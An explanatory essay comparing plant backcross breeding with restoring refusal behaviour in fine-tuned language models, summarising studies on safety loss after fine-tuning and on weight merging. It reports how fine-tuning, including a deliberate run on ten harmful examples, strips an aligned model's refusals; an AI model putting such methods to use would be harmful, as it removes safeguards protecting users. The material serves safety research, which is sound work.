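# Backcross Breeding as a Guide to Restoring Safety in Fine-Tuned AI Models

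## Backcross breeding and the loss of safety in fine-tuned models

Backcross breeding moves one useful gene into a crop variety that is already good in most other respects. The breeder crosses the variety with a plant that carries the gene, then crosses the offspring back to the original variety, generation after generation, until little of the other plant's DNA remains except the gene. Developers of language models face a similar problem. When they take a model that has learned to decline harmful requests and train it for a new task, it often declines fewer of those requests afterwards. They want to keep the new skill and recover the old behaviour.

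A typical example is Samba Mahsuri, a popular Indian rice variety that is vulnerable to bacterial blight, a leaf disease. Other rice plants carry resistance genes, including *xa5*, *xa13* and *Xa21*. Breeders have moved these three genes into Samba Mahsuri by backcrossing, and *Marker-assisted backcrossing* (Hasan, Rafii and colleagues, 2015) lists that programme alongside several dozen others in rice. The plants that supply such genes tend to be poor crops, so a farmer who grows Samba Mahsuri wants only their resistance.

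Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the corresponding case for language models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of a set of harmful test requests before this fine-tuning and 75.4% afterwards.

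### How a backcross programme works

A plant's genes lie along its chromosomes, long molecules of DNA that come in pairs (rice has twelve pairs). One of each pair comes from the mother plant and the other from the father, so the plant has two copies of every gene, and the copies may differ. When the plant makes pollen or egg cells, the paired chromosomes line up and exchange stretches of DNA, a process called recombination. Each pollen grain or egg cell then receives one chromosome from each pair, usually a patchwork of the two originals.

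Genes at opposite ends of a chromosome separate easily in this shuffle, but neighbouring genes are nearly always inherited together, because only an exchange in the narrow gap between them can separate them. Geneticists measure this distance in centimorgans (cM). Over short distances, 1 cM means about a 1% chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes.

Breeders call the elite variety the recurrent parent and the plant with the wanted gene the donor. Crossing them produces the F1 generation, in which every plant has one chromosome set from each parent. The breeder then crosses the F1 plants with the recurrent parent to produce the first backcross generation, BC1. Each BC1 plant has one chromosome set from the recurrent parent and one from an F1 plant, which mixes segments from both original parents. About half of the BC1 plants inherit the wanted gene. To find them, the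 breeder can expose all the BC1 plants to the disease and see which stay healthy, or test for a marker, a measurable DNA difference that shows which parent a stretch of chromosome came from. The breeder crosses the chosen plants with the recurrent parent again to produce BC2, and so on. According to Hasan and colleagues, breeders who don't use markers generally make six to eight backcrosses.

At this point the plants have only one copy of the wanted gene, because every cross to the recurrent parent supplies one chromosome of each pair without it. The breeder therefore lets the last generation self-pollinate and keeps the offspring with two copies, which will pass the gene to all their seed.

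Donor DNA on the other chromosomes is fairly easy to lose, because each cross removes about half of what is left. DNA close to the wanted gene is harder to remove, because selecting plants with the gene also selects the nearby DNA, whatever its effects. This is called linkage drag, and Hasan and colleagues give low yield and susceptibility to disease as examples of the damage. More crosses, or more plants to choose from, make it more likely that recombination will separate the gene from the nearby DNA. Neither helps against pleiotropy, where a single gene affects several traits. If the resistance gene itself lowers the yield, recombination cannot separate the two effects.

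The recurrent parent must also be worth recovering, and breeders must be able to test reliably for the wanted trait in every generation, or they will lose the gene without noticing. Backcrossing works best for traits controlled by one or a few genes.

### How a language model gains a skill and loses refusals

A language model produces text piece by piece, using weights that determine its output. The models discussed here have several billion weights. Training changes them in small steps to make the text in the training examples more probable. After a long first phase on general text, developers add safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer, and direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers.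 The result is an aligned model, which refuses requests for things such as malicious software.

Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions or a company's support conversations. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes fewer computing resources, freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones, called the adapter. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix *W* the developer wants to adapt, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter needs only about 131,000 weights for this matrix. Gilestro (2026) likens the frozen model to a shared textbook and the adapter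 to one specialist's margin notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*.

The update is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the aligned model's weights. With LoRA, the update to each matrix *W* is the product *BA*, which the developer can keep separate or permanently add to *W*.

Merging makes a new model from the weights of existing ones. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to combine the capabilities of several models without additional training. In the simplest version, the developer averages the models weight by weight. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning* (2024) uses merging to recover safety, by choosing weights between those of the aligned model and its fine-tuned version.

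To measure safety, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually another language model, label each response. The safety rate is the share of responses labeled safe. Many papers instead report the share of harmful responses, sometimes called the attack success rate. In the Llama case above, the safety rate fell from 93.8% to 24.6%. A model could reach a perfect safety rate by refusing everything, so researchers also need to measure task accuracy (the score on the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach) and over-refusal (the tendency to decline harmless requests).

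### How large the loss is

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and tested them with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only the fives as harmful. In one of the study's deliberate attacks, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

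The other part, which is the one that matters for the comparison with breeding, concerned users with no bad intentions. One pass through the Alpaca data raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, another harmless collection of instructions, raised the rate somewhat less in both models. Safety declined more consistently on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in the other categories.

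*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger figure, stating that harmless fine-tuning with LoRA can raise the rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%, and credits the finding to the 2023 study. Qi and colleagues report lower rates for harmless data, and their LoRA run on Alpaca took Llama-2 to 25.2%. They found greater losses with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, but those runs changed all the weights instead of using LoRA. The figure fits *HyperSafe*'s own measurements much better. The aligned LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful responses to 4.0% of 700 test requests, and to 41.0% after fine-tuning on OpenHermes, a general instruction collection. That result is near the top of the range, and the average across twelve fine-tuned versions of the model was 22.4%. For a second model, Qwen2-7B, the average rose from 3.6% to 19.2%. "Under 5% to about 20%" would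 be a fairer summary of these experiments, with 40% as a bad case.

The Llama-3.1 result at the start of this section is far worse than any of these averages. It is also odd because the 100 Alpaca examples made the model less safe without making it measurably better at anything, like a breeding donor without a wanted gene. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and its scores on two other general tests also fell.

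The runs by Aliev and colleagues match the breeding problem more closely, because the model did gain a skill. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 88.1% while its harmful responses rose from 4.0% to 37.7%. But a larger gain in accuracy did not always bring a larger loss of safety. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose even more, from 41.2% to 89.4%, and harmful responses reached only 12.1%. The gap in harmful responses between the two datasets was much narrower in Qwen2-7B (43.1% and 32.9%), so these results are not enough to call one dataset safe and the other dangerous.

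Studies disagree on whether LoRA harms safety less than full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples reduced Llama-3.1's unsafe answers to 2.4%, below the original model's rate, but 5,000 examples raised them to 44.8%. In the 2023 study, LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning on the same data, and Aliev and colleagues found the same on PIQA. The amount of data and the training settings probably explain some of the disagreement. For example, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate four times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

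More safety training beforehand gave little protection in their experiments. They first trained Llama-3.1 on 256 additional safety examples, which reduced its rate of unsafe answers to zero, but fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7%. With about 10,000 safety examples, the rate rose from zero to 59.6%. Fine-tuned models seem to lose their refusals more than their ability to recognize harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests after the refusals have weakened.

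The direction of the effect is well established, but its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the settings. Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because each paper used its own judge and some used different test requests. Most of the models have only seven or eight billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones are as fragile.

### The correspondence, and where it first gives way

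| Plant breeding | Language models |
|---|---|
| Recurrent parent: the elite variety | Aligned model |
| Donor: the plant with the wanted gene | Fine-tuned model |
| Wanted gene | New skill |
| Linkage drag | Loss of safety |
| Cross back to the recurrent parent | Merging with the aligned model |

The fourth row is the least certain. It assumes that the loss of safety is like a gene next to the wanted one, close to it but separable. The loss might instead resemble donor DNA on an unrelated chromosome, which a few crosses would remove. Or it might resemble pleiotropy. If so, the same weight changes would both produce the skill and weaken refusal, and repeated backcrossing would not help.

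There is a difference in the second row too. A donor plant has an ancestry of its own. It may differ from the elite variety in a great many places, and the breeder knows only the differences that somebody has looked for. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, descends from the aligned model. Qi and colleagues write its weights as θ + Δθ, where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model and Δθ for the update. Anyone who has both models can subtract one from the other and obtain every change exactly. (A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's interface has neither set of weights, so only the company could do this.)

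A developer can restore the aligned model at once by removing the whole fine-tuning update, whereas a breeder approaches the recurrent parent gradually and may never fully recover it. But removing the whole update also removes the skill. Subtracting the aligned model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows the size of each change but not its function. A change may serve the skill, weaken refusal, do both, or have no important effect. A breeder with a well-mapped resistance gene knows where the wanted gene is, despite knowing much less about the donor as a whole. A resistance gene also occupies a small region of a chromosome, while a skill may not be confined to a small region of the weights.

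A mutant line may be a closer biological parallel than an ordinary donor. Geneticists sometimes treat a variety's seed with a chemical that causes mutations, pick out a plant with a useful new trait, and backcross it to the untreated variety to remove the other mutations. Here the donor descends from the recurrent parent, and the same treatment produced both the wanted change and the unwanted ones.

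### Where the comparison comes from

Some writers on alignment prefer breeding to natural selection as an analogy for AI training, because a developer, like a breeder, decides which conditions the learner meets and which traits to reward. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) compares repeated model merging to artificial selection. Users pick which models to merge, much as breeders pick which animals or plants to mate, and work towards one model that can do every task in a set.

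Gilestro's September 2026 paper takes the biology furthest, applying the mathematics of population genetics to successive generations of models and treating merging as a form of sexual reproduction. The closest it comes to a backcross is a "seed bank", in which a model merges with its ancestor from three generations earlier. That ancestor changes as the generations advance, though, whereas a backcross uses the same recurrent parent throughout. The experiments measure skills but not safety.

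As of December 2026, there appears to be no published work that uses backcrossing as a method or a model for restoring safety after fine-tuning. Researchers have developed many other methods, but they did not derive them from plant breeding. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys a number of these methods. The pairings in the table are therefore inferences from two separate literatures, and most of the relevant experiments were designed to answer other questions.

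## Returning toward the original: repeated backcrosses and weight averaging

Each backcross halves the average amount of donor DNA, just as averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model halves the weight changes from fine-tuning. But a breeder can keep the wanted gene whole while the rest of the donor's DNA shrinks, and simple averaging cannot preserve a skill this way.

### The halving rule in plants

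Breeders normally start with two parents that breed true, meaning each plant's two copies of every gene are alike. Every F1 plant then gets exactly half its DNA from each parent (*A look-ahead Monte Carlo simulation method for improving parental selection*), so its donor share is 1/2.

Of a BC1 plant's two chromosome sets, the one from the recurrent parent contains no donor DNA, and the one from the F1 plant is on average half donor DNA. Over the two sets together, the donor share is (0 + 1/2)/2, or 1/4. Later crosses work the same way. If a plant has a donor share of *d*, its pollen and egg cells have the same share on average, and crossing it with the recurrent parent gives offspring with an average share of *d*/2. After *n* backcrosses, the expected donor share is therefore

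1/2^(*n*+1)

and the recurrent parent's share is 1 − 1/2^(*n*+1). Hasan and colleagues give the same formula and put the recurrent parent's share at 99.2% after six backcrosses.

These shares count the DNA in both chromosome sets. A BC1 plant with a donor share of 25% still has a donor copy at about half the positions in its genome, each paired with a copy from the recurrent parent. The formula gives the average donor share without selection. Individual plants vary around that average, and donor DNA near the wanted gene disappears more slowly.

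Real backcross programmes can come close to the formula. *Construction of Chromosome Segment Substitution Lines in Peanut* reports that the average share from a wild donor fell from 24.6% in BC1 to 3.0% in BC4, compared with the formula's 25% and 3.1%. The match is partly luck, because the breeders used markers to select plants and deliberately kept certain wild segments.

The wanted gene would become rare too if the breeder did nothing to keep it. A plant with one copy passes it to about half its offspring, so after six backcrosses without selection only one plant in 64 would carry it. Breeders prevent this by discarding the plants without the gene before each new cross, a step that *Amylose content in rice* describes for the BC1 generation. The plants they keep have the complete gene, just as it was in the donor. After six rounds, the donor still supplies one of the two copies at that position,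 but only about 0.8% of the DNA on chromosomes that do not carry the gene. (If the gene is recessive, a single copy has no visible effect and the breeder needs a marker or an extra test to find it. The gene itself is still intact.)

### The same arithmetic in model weights

The fine-tuned model's weights are θ + Δθ, the aligned model's weights plus the update. Linear interpolation averages the two models weight by weight, but they need not count equally. If λ is the fine-tuned model's portion of the average, the merged weights are

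(1 − λ)θ + λ(θ + Δθ) = θ + λΔθ

A λ of 0 gives the aligned model and a λ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model. With a LoRA adapter, the developer gets the same result by multiplying the update *BA* by λ.

Now suppose the developer averages this merged model with the aligned model in equal parts. The new weights are

½θ + ½(θ + λΔθ) = θ + (λ/2)Δθ

so each further averaging halves λ. The fine-tuned model corresponds to the donor, the first average to the F1 and the second to BC1. From there the numbers match exactly.

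| Plant generation | Recurrent parent's share | Averagings with the aligned model | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| BC1 | 75% | 2 | 0.25 |
| BC2 | 87.5% | 3 | 0.125 |
| BC3 | 93.75% | 4 | 0.063 |
| BC4 | 96.9% | 5 | 0.031 |
| BC6 | 99.2% | 7 | 0.008 |

Unlike backcrossing, weight averaging removes wanted changes at the same rate as unwanted ones. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.20 to 0.28, which helps with the new skill, and lowered another from 0.50 to 0.42, which weakens refusals. (Real changes rarely have such clear roles.) Averaging with the original model once gives weights of 0.24 and 0.46, and doing it again gives 0.22 and 0.48. Each round halves what remains of both changes, so the balance between them stays the same. After seven rounds, the model has less than 1% of the changes that produced its skill, whereas a plant still has the whole gene for the wanted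 trait after seven backcrosses.

Without training between rounds, repeatedly averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned original achieves nothing that a single weighted average can't. Every result has the form θ + λΔθ, where θ is the aligned model's weights, Δθ is the change from fine-tuning, and λ is the fraction of that change kept. A developer can set λ to 1/128 in one step instead of halving it seven times, or set it to 0.7, which repeated halving never reaches. Repeated crossing helps a breeder because each cross produces plants with different combinations of DNA to choose from, whereas averaging the same two models in the same proportions always gives the same result.

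### Blending and particulate inheritance

Nineteenth-century biologists faced the same question of dilution. In *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin considered the fate of a "sport", a rare individual born with a useful new trait. In one example, the sport is twice as likely to survive as any other individual, but it has to mate with ordinary ones. Jenkin assumed that its offspring would be intermediate between the two, so the advantage shrinks to an eighth of its original size by the time of the great-grandchildren and is too small to notice after a few generations. He concluded that natural selection could not establish such a trait. The University of Utah's *Jenkin's "swamping" argument*, a reading guide for students, describes the rare variant as swamped by backcrossing with the common type.

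Jenkin also considered the opposite assumption, that all the descendants kept the trait in full, however little of their ancestry came from the sport. They would then soon replace the old variety, which seemed to him to contradict ordinary experience.

Blending inheritance is the idea that offspring are a mixture of their parents, like two paints stirred together. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher, in *The Nature of Inheritance*, worked out how quickly it would remove differences from a population. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which two parents differ from the average in some inherited measurement, such as height. Under blending, their child differs from the average by (*x* + *y*)/2. Variance, the usual measure of variability, is the average of the squared differences, so the children's variance is the average of (*x*² + 2*xy* + *y*²)/4. If the parents pair up at random, the *xy*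 term averages to zero, and the other two terms add up to half the parents' variance. Blending therefore halves inherited variability in every generation, so less than a thousandth of it could be ten generations old.

Gregor Mendel's experiments showed in 1865 that inheritance is in fact particulate, meaning that genes do not mix. A plant with two different copies of a gene passes on one or the other unchanged, with equal chance. If its partner has two identical copies, then in Fisher's account about half the offspring will have two different copies and half will have two alike. This happens at the wanted gene in every backcross, so breeders can recover the gene at full strength from a plant that is otherwise almost entirely the recurrent parent.

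Weight averaging follows the blending rule, as Gilestro points out, although strictly, blending describes a model trained on the average of its parents' outputs, which is not the same as averaging their weights. If only one of *N* parents has a particular update, the average keeps 1/*N* of it, which is the dilution Jenkin described. Gilestro adds that even under blending, Jenkin's arithmetic fails as an objection to Darwin if the same mutation keeps occurring. A fine-tuned skill does not recur in this way unless the developer trains the model again.

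Averaging a specialist's weights with those of other models does not always weaken its skill. Gilestro trained three specialist adapters for the same seven-billion-weight model, each on a different family of puzzles or sums, and averaged them. On easy tasks, the averaged model still scored perfectly in two of the three families, because the original model could nearly do them already. On hard tasks, it scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, while a system that sent each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. The system that chose between specialists is closer to particulate inheritance, because it keeps each specialist intact.

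### When a single λ is enough

If task accuracy and safety both changed in direct proportion to λ, merging could not keep most of the gain in accuracy while undoing most of the loss of safety. At a λ of 0.8, the model would keep 80% of both the gain and the loss, and at 0.2 it would keep 20% of both.

Behaviour can change much more abruptly than the weights. Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with either a refusal or an answer, whichever it scores higher. In the aligned model the refusal leads by 3 points, and in the fine-tuned model the answer leads by 1. If the refusal's lead changes steadily with λ, it equals 3 − 4λ and reaches zero at a λ of 0.75. Below that value the model refuses, even with nearly three-quarters of the update. The threshold varies across harmful requests and across the questions in the task. If most of the task's thresholds are at low values of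 λ and most of the refusals' are at high ones, then at values in between the model can do most of the task and still refuse most harmful requests.

Steady change is a simplification, because a language model passes its calculations through many layers, and a change in one layer can strengthen or cancel the effect of a change in another. An average of two good models can be worse than both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this risk using the loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors on some set of data. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss at every point on the straight line between their weights is at most slightly higher than the worse model's loss. Independently trained networks often lack this property. They may arrange the same internal features in a different order, so averaging combines unrelated parts.

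Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually have linear mode connectivity, meaning that loss does not rise much along the straight line between their weights. An aligned model and its own fine-tuned version are especially closely related, which favours merging. Song and Zheng also show that, under certain assumptions, the halfway model's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most an amount proportional to the square of the distance between their weights. Lighter fine-tuning should therefore make merging more predictable. However, this is weak assurance of safety, because linear mode connectivity on harmful requests would only mean that the merged model is not much worse than the fine-tuned one, whose behaviour is the problem.

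The developer has to test several values of λ. The invented figures below describe two fine-tuned models that learned the same task equally well but lose their refusals at different points.

| λ | Task accuracy, both models | Safety rate, model A | Safety rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 95% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

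Suppose the developer requires a task accuracy of at least 76% and a safety rate of at least 95%. Of the λ values in the table, 0.5 is the lowest that meets the accuracy requirement. For model A, the highest that meets the safety requirement is 0.75, so both 0.5 and 0.75 are acceptable. For model B, the highest that meets the safety requirement is 0.25, where accuracy is only 72%, so none of the values meets both requirements.

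More generally, if accuracy rises and safety falls as λ increases, a single λ can meet both targets only when the smallest λ that preserves the skill is no larger than the largest λ that is safe enough. Repeated halving can miss this range even when it exists. If the developer wanted 78% accuracy from model A, λ would have to be between about 0.63 and 0.75, but halving goes from 1 to 0.5.

### One merge after fine-tuning

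Farn, Su and colleagues tested this approach most directly in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024; EMNLP proceedings, 2025). They used LoRA to fine-tune three aligned models (LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on four tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' medical questions, writing code and calling software tools. They trained each combination of model and task three times with different random seeds, then merged each fine-tuned model once with its aligned original. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best task score on a validation set, without considering safety.

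They measured safety on two sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, which has 520, and HEx-PHI, the set of 330 from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. A classifier called WildGuard judged the responses. These are the results for LLaMA-3, with the harmful responses on HEx-PHI:

| Task | Task score: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged | Harmful responses: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
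| Reasoning | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

(The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely the model's answers resemble reference answers, on a scale where 1 is best.)

Merging worked best on the medical task, where it removed more than nine-tenths of the increase in harmful responses without lowering the task score. On AdvBench, the rate fell from 30.1% to 0.3%. Behaviour on the medical task clearly did not change in proportion to λ. For reasoning, merging removed only a little over half of the increase on HEx-PHI.

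In nine of the twelve combinations of model and task, the merged model did better at the task than both the aligned and the fine-tuned model. In the other three it trailed the fine-tuned model by 0.003 or less. If merging only diluted the new skill, the merged model should have done worse than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may have pushed the weights somewhat too far towards the training examples, so a smaller step in the same direction worked better on new ones. Farn and colleagues saw better results from stopping training early, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

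Safety gains were less consistent in the other two models. Merging reduced Qwen2.5's harmful responses on HEx-PHI from 17.9% to 12.3% after reasoning training, but only from 12.4% to 11.1% after medical training. Fine-tuning for tool use had slightly lowered the rate from the aligned model's 9.1% to 8.1%, and merging raised it to 9.4%. Because the aligned Qwen2.5 was less safe than LLaMA-3 to begin with, returning to it could not close the gap. A breeder who chooses a mediocre recurrent parent has the same problem. In Gemma-2, merging after code training reduced harmful responses from 5.8% to 3.0%, while the aligned model gave none.

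Because Farn and colleagues chose λ by task score alone, they could easily have chosen a value above the safe maximum. This may explain the results of two other merging methods. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and DARE randomly drops some of the changes and enlarges the rest. On LLaMA-3's medical task, both scored slightly higher than linear interpolation, at 0.579 and 0.576, but left harmful responses at 24.3% and 23.4%. A developer who also checked safety on the validation examples might have chosen a smaller λ and lost very little of the skill.

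Farn and colleagues compared merging with two common ways of restraining training: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Their results for these two methods are mixed, though they describe both as slightly improving safety. For LLaMA-3 on reasoning, dropout raised harmful responses on HEx-PHI from 12.4% to 36.0%, and weight decay to 30.7%.

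Merging also restored much of LLaMA-3's ability to follow detailed instructions, which had declined most after the reasoning and medical training. It improved safety at other model sizes, from 1.5 to 9 billion weights, but some categories of harmful request showed no improvement. The experiments trained models only on harmless data, tested them only with direct requests rather than tricks to get around refusals, and did not measure over-refusal. They show that a single λ can work well for some models and tasks, but not that a suitable λ always exists.

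### Merging in every generation

Farn and colleagues merged each model once. Gilestro's six-generation experiment shows what can happen when merging is repeated, with training between merges. It measured skills but not safety, so it is evidence only about whether merging weakens skills.

Three lineages started from the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Each generation of a lineage learned one of six skills, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to, through further training of its parent's LoRA adapter. The training set had 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones, to reduce forgetting. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so at first each had skills the others lacked, but by the end all had been trained on the same six.

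After training, a lineage might merge its adapter with a partner's, depending on the rule Gilestro was testing. The merge weighted the two adapters 50:50, 30:70 or 70:30, whichever did best on validation questions. Gilestro ran each rule with three random seeds and measured accuracy across all six skills on separate test questions.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge in the first two generations, then stop | 0.793 |
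| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.792 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a contemporary from another lineage | 0.27 |

Always merging with a contemporary did no harm for three generations, but accuracy then fell from 0.65 to 0.27, and to 0.24 on skills the lineage had already learned. The final result was similar, 0.31, when examples generated by the models replaced the stored examples of old skills. Gilestro attributes part of the damage to the merged models having conflicting ways of answering the same kind of question, a conflict that a lineage does not have with its own ancestor.

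The ancestor was a much better partner, but merging with it still lowered accuracy by about 0.14 compared with never merging. It lacked the lineage's three most recent skills, and with the mixing weights Gilestro allowed, every merge removed between 30% and 70% of what the lineage had changed since the ancestor. Later training included some examples of the older skills and could repair some of the damage, but apparently not all of it. Farn and colleagues could keep up to 90% of the update, had only one skill to preserve and did not have to merge again afterwards. These differences probably explain much of why their results differed from Gilestro's, though no experiment has tested them separately.

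Keeping the unmerged model unless a merged one scored higher on the validation questions prevented the collapse. Accuracy was at first higher than with no merging (0.68 against 0.60), but the lead disappeared. The proportion of merges rejected rose from 44% in the first generation to 100% in the sixth. Always stopping merging after two generations worked equally well, so the benefit came from stopping in time, not from choosing particular merges. A single model that learned all six skills without any merging also reached 0.80.

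Gilestro then added selection between lineages, replacing the weakest with a copy of the strongest after each generation. Lineages that never merged finished at 0.804 and those with the option to merge finished at 0.793, so selection did not give merging a lasting advantage either.

A developer trying to restore safety could use the same check before accepting a merge, but would have to change what it measures. Gilestro's version compares only task accuracy, so it would reject a merge that restored nearly all of a model's refusals if accuracy fell by a single point.

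## Linkage drag: what comes along with the wanted trait

The halving rule applies to donor DNA that can separate freely from the wanted gene. The donor segment around the gene shrinks much more slowly. After six backcrosses, about a third of the chromosome carrying the gene may still come from the donor, even in a plant that has lost nearly all the donor DNA on its other chromosomes.

### The length of the donor segment

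The expected length follows from a simple model of recombination in which crossovers, the points where paired chromosomes exchange DNA, occur independently of one another, with an average of one per morgan (100 cM) in each generation. The chance of no crossover within *x* morgans of the gene on one side is then e^(−*x*) per generation. That stretch stays attached to the gene through *t* backcrosses only if no crossover occurs within it in any generation, which has a probability of e^(−*tx*).

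Adding up these probabilities from the gene to the end of the chromosome, a distance *L* away, gives the average length of the donor segment on that side:

∫₀ᴸ e^(−*tx*) d*x* = (1 − e^(−*tL*))/*t*

In *The Length of the Intact Donor Chromosome Segment Around a Target Gene*, Frisch and Melchinger (2001) trace this result to Fisher and Hanson. In 1949, Fisher treated the chromosome as endless and got 1/*t*. Ten years later, Hanson allowed for the chromosome's end.

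For a gene in the middle of a 100 cM chromosome, *L* is 0.5 morgans on each side. After six backcrosses, the formula gives (1 − e^(−3))/6, or 0.158 morgans (15.8 cM), on each side and about 32 cM in all. Stam and Zeven (1981) also arrived at 32 cM in *The theoretical proportion of the donor genome in near-isogenic lines of self-fertilizers*, using a fuller calculation that allows for donor pieces elsewhere on the same chromosome. The chance that the plant still has a donor copy at a given position on any other chromosome is only 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

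| Backcrosses | Donor segment around the gene | Unlinked positions with a donor copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7 cM | 50% |
| 2 | 63.2 cM | 25% |
| 4 | 43.2 cM | 6.3% |
| 6 | 31.7 cM | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.9 cM | 0.1% |
| 20 | 10.0 cM | 0.0001% |

After the first few backcrosses, the breeder has to double the total number of crosses to halve the segment's length. Shortening it from 20 cM to 10 cM takes ten more generations.

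The length of the donor segment that comes along also depends on the gene's position on the chromosome. Wall et al. (2005), in *Genomic contributions in livestock gene introgression programmes*, considered a gene 10 cM from one end of a 100 cM chromosome. After six backcrosses and a final cross to produce animals with two copies of the gene, the formula predicts a segment of 21 cM, and their simulations agreed. For a gene in the middle of the chromosome, the segment would be 28 cM.

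These are averages, and real segments vary widely. Young and Tanksley (1989), in *RFLP analysis of the size of chromosomal segments retained around the Tm-2*, examined tomato varieties into which breeders had moved *Tm-2*, a gene for resistance to tobacco mosaic virus, from a related species. The donor segments ranged from about 4 cM to over 51 cM, and the longest included an entire arm of chromosome 9. Frisch and Melchinger give the number of backcrosses as six. Chance alone could account for a segment that long. Ignoring the ends of the chromosome, the model predicts that about one plant in five will have a segment longer than 51 cM after six backcrosses.

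Young and Tanksley also tested leftover seed from earlier generations of two of the breeding programmes. The breeders had rarely picked plants with a crossover close to the gene, because plants look equally resistant whether the segment is long or short. Young and Tanksley estimated that two generations of breeding with markers near the gene could shorten the segment as much as 100 generations without them.

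### Why a little donor DNA always stays

If a breeder tests a marker 10 cM from the gene and picks a plant with the donor's gene but the recurrent parent's version of the marker, a crossover must have occurred between the gene and the marker. The crossover is about equally likely to be anywhere in that gap, so on average half of it, 5 cM, still comes from the donor. For a marker at distance *y* and a plant found in the first backcross generation, Frisch and Melchinger give the exact average as tanh(*y*/2), which is very close to *y*/2 for short distances. Without the marker, the average donor segment on that side is still longer than 5 cM after 15 backcrosses.

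Peng, Sun and Mumm (2013), in *Optimized breeding strategies for multiple trait integration*, simulated this in maize, with a genetic map of 1,788 cM and 1,000 plants per generation. In one set of runs they selected only for the wanted gene. In the others they also selected against donor DNA, using either markers every 20 cM across the whole genome or markers every 1 cM in the 20 cM region around the gene. These are the average amounts of donor DNA left in that region:

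| Selection | BC1 | BC2 | BC4 | BC10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene only | 19.5 cM | 18.9 cM | 17.7 cM | 14.7 cM |
| Gene and whole genome | 18.0 cM | 15.6 cM | 12.0 cM | 10.7 cM |
| Gene and surrounding region | 9.7 cM | 1.8 cM | 1.0 cM | 0.9 cM |

Selection on the whole genome cleared almost everything except the drag. After ten backcrosses, 12.07 cM of donor DNA remained, of which 10.72 cM lay in the region around the gene. Selection on the region itself reduced its donor DNA to about 1 cM by BC4, but six more backcrosses only brought it down to 0.91 cM. (Peng and colleagues went on to compare ways of combining the two kinds of selection.)

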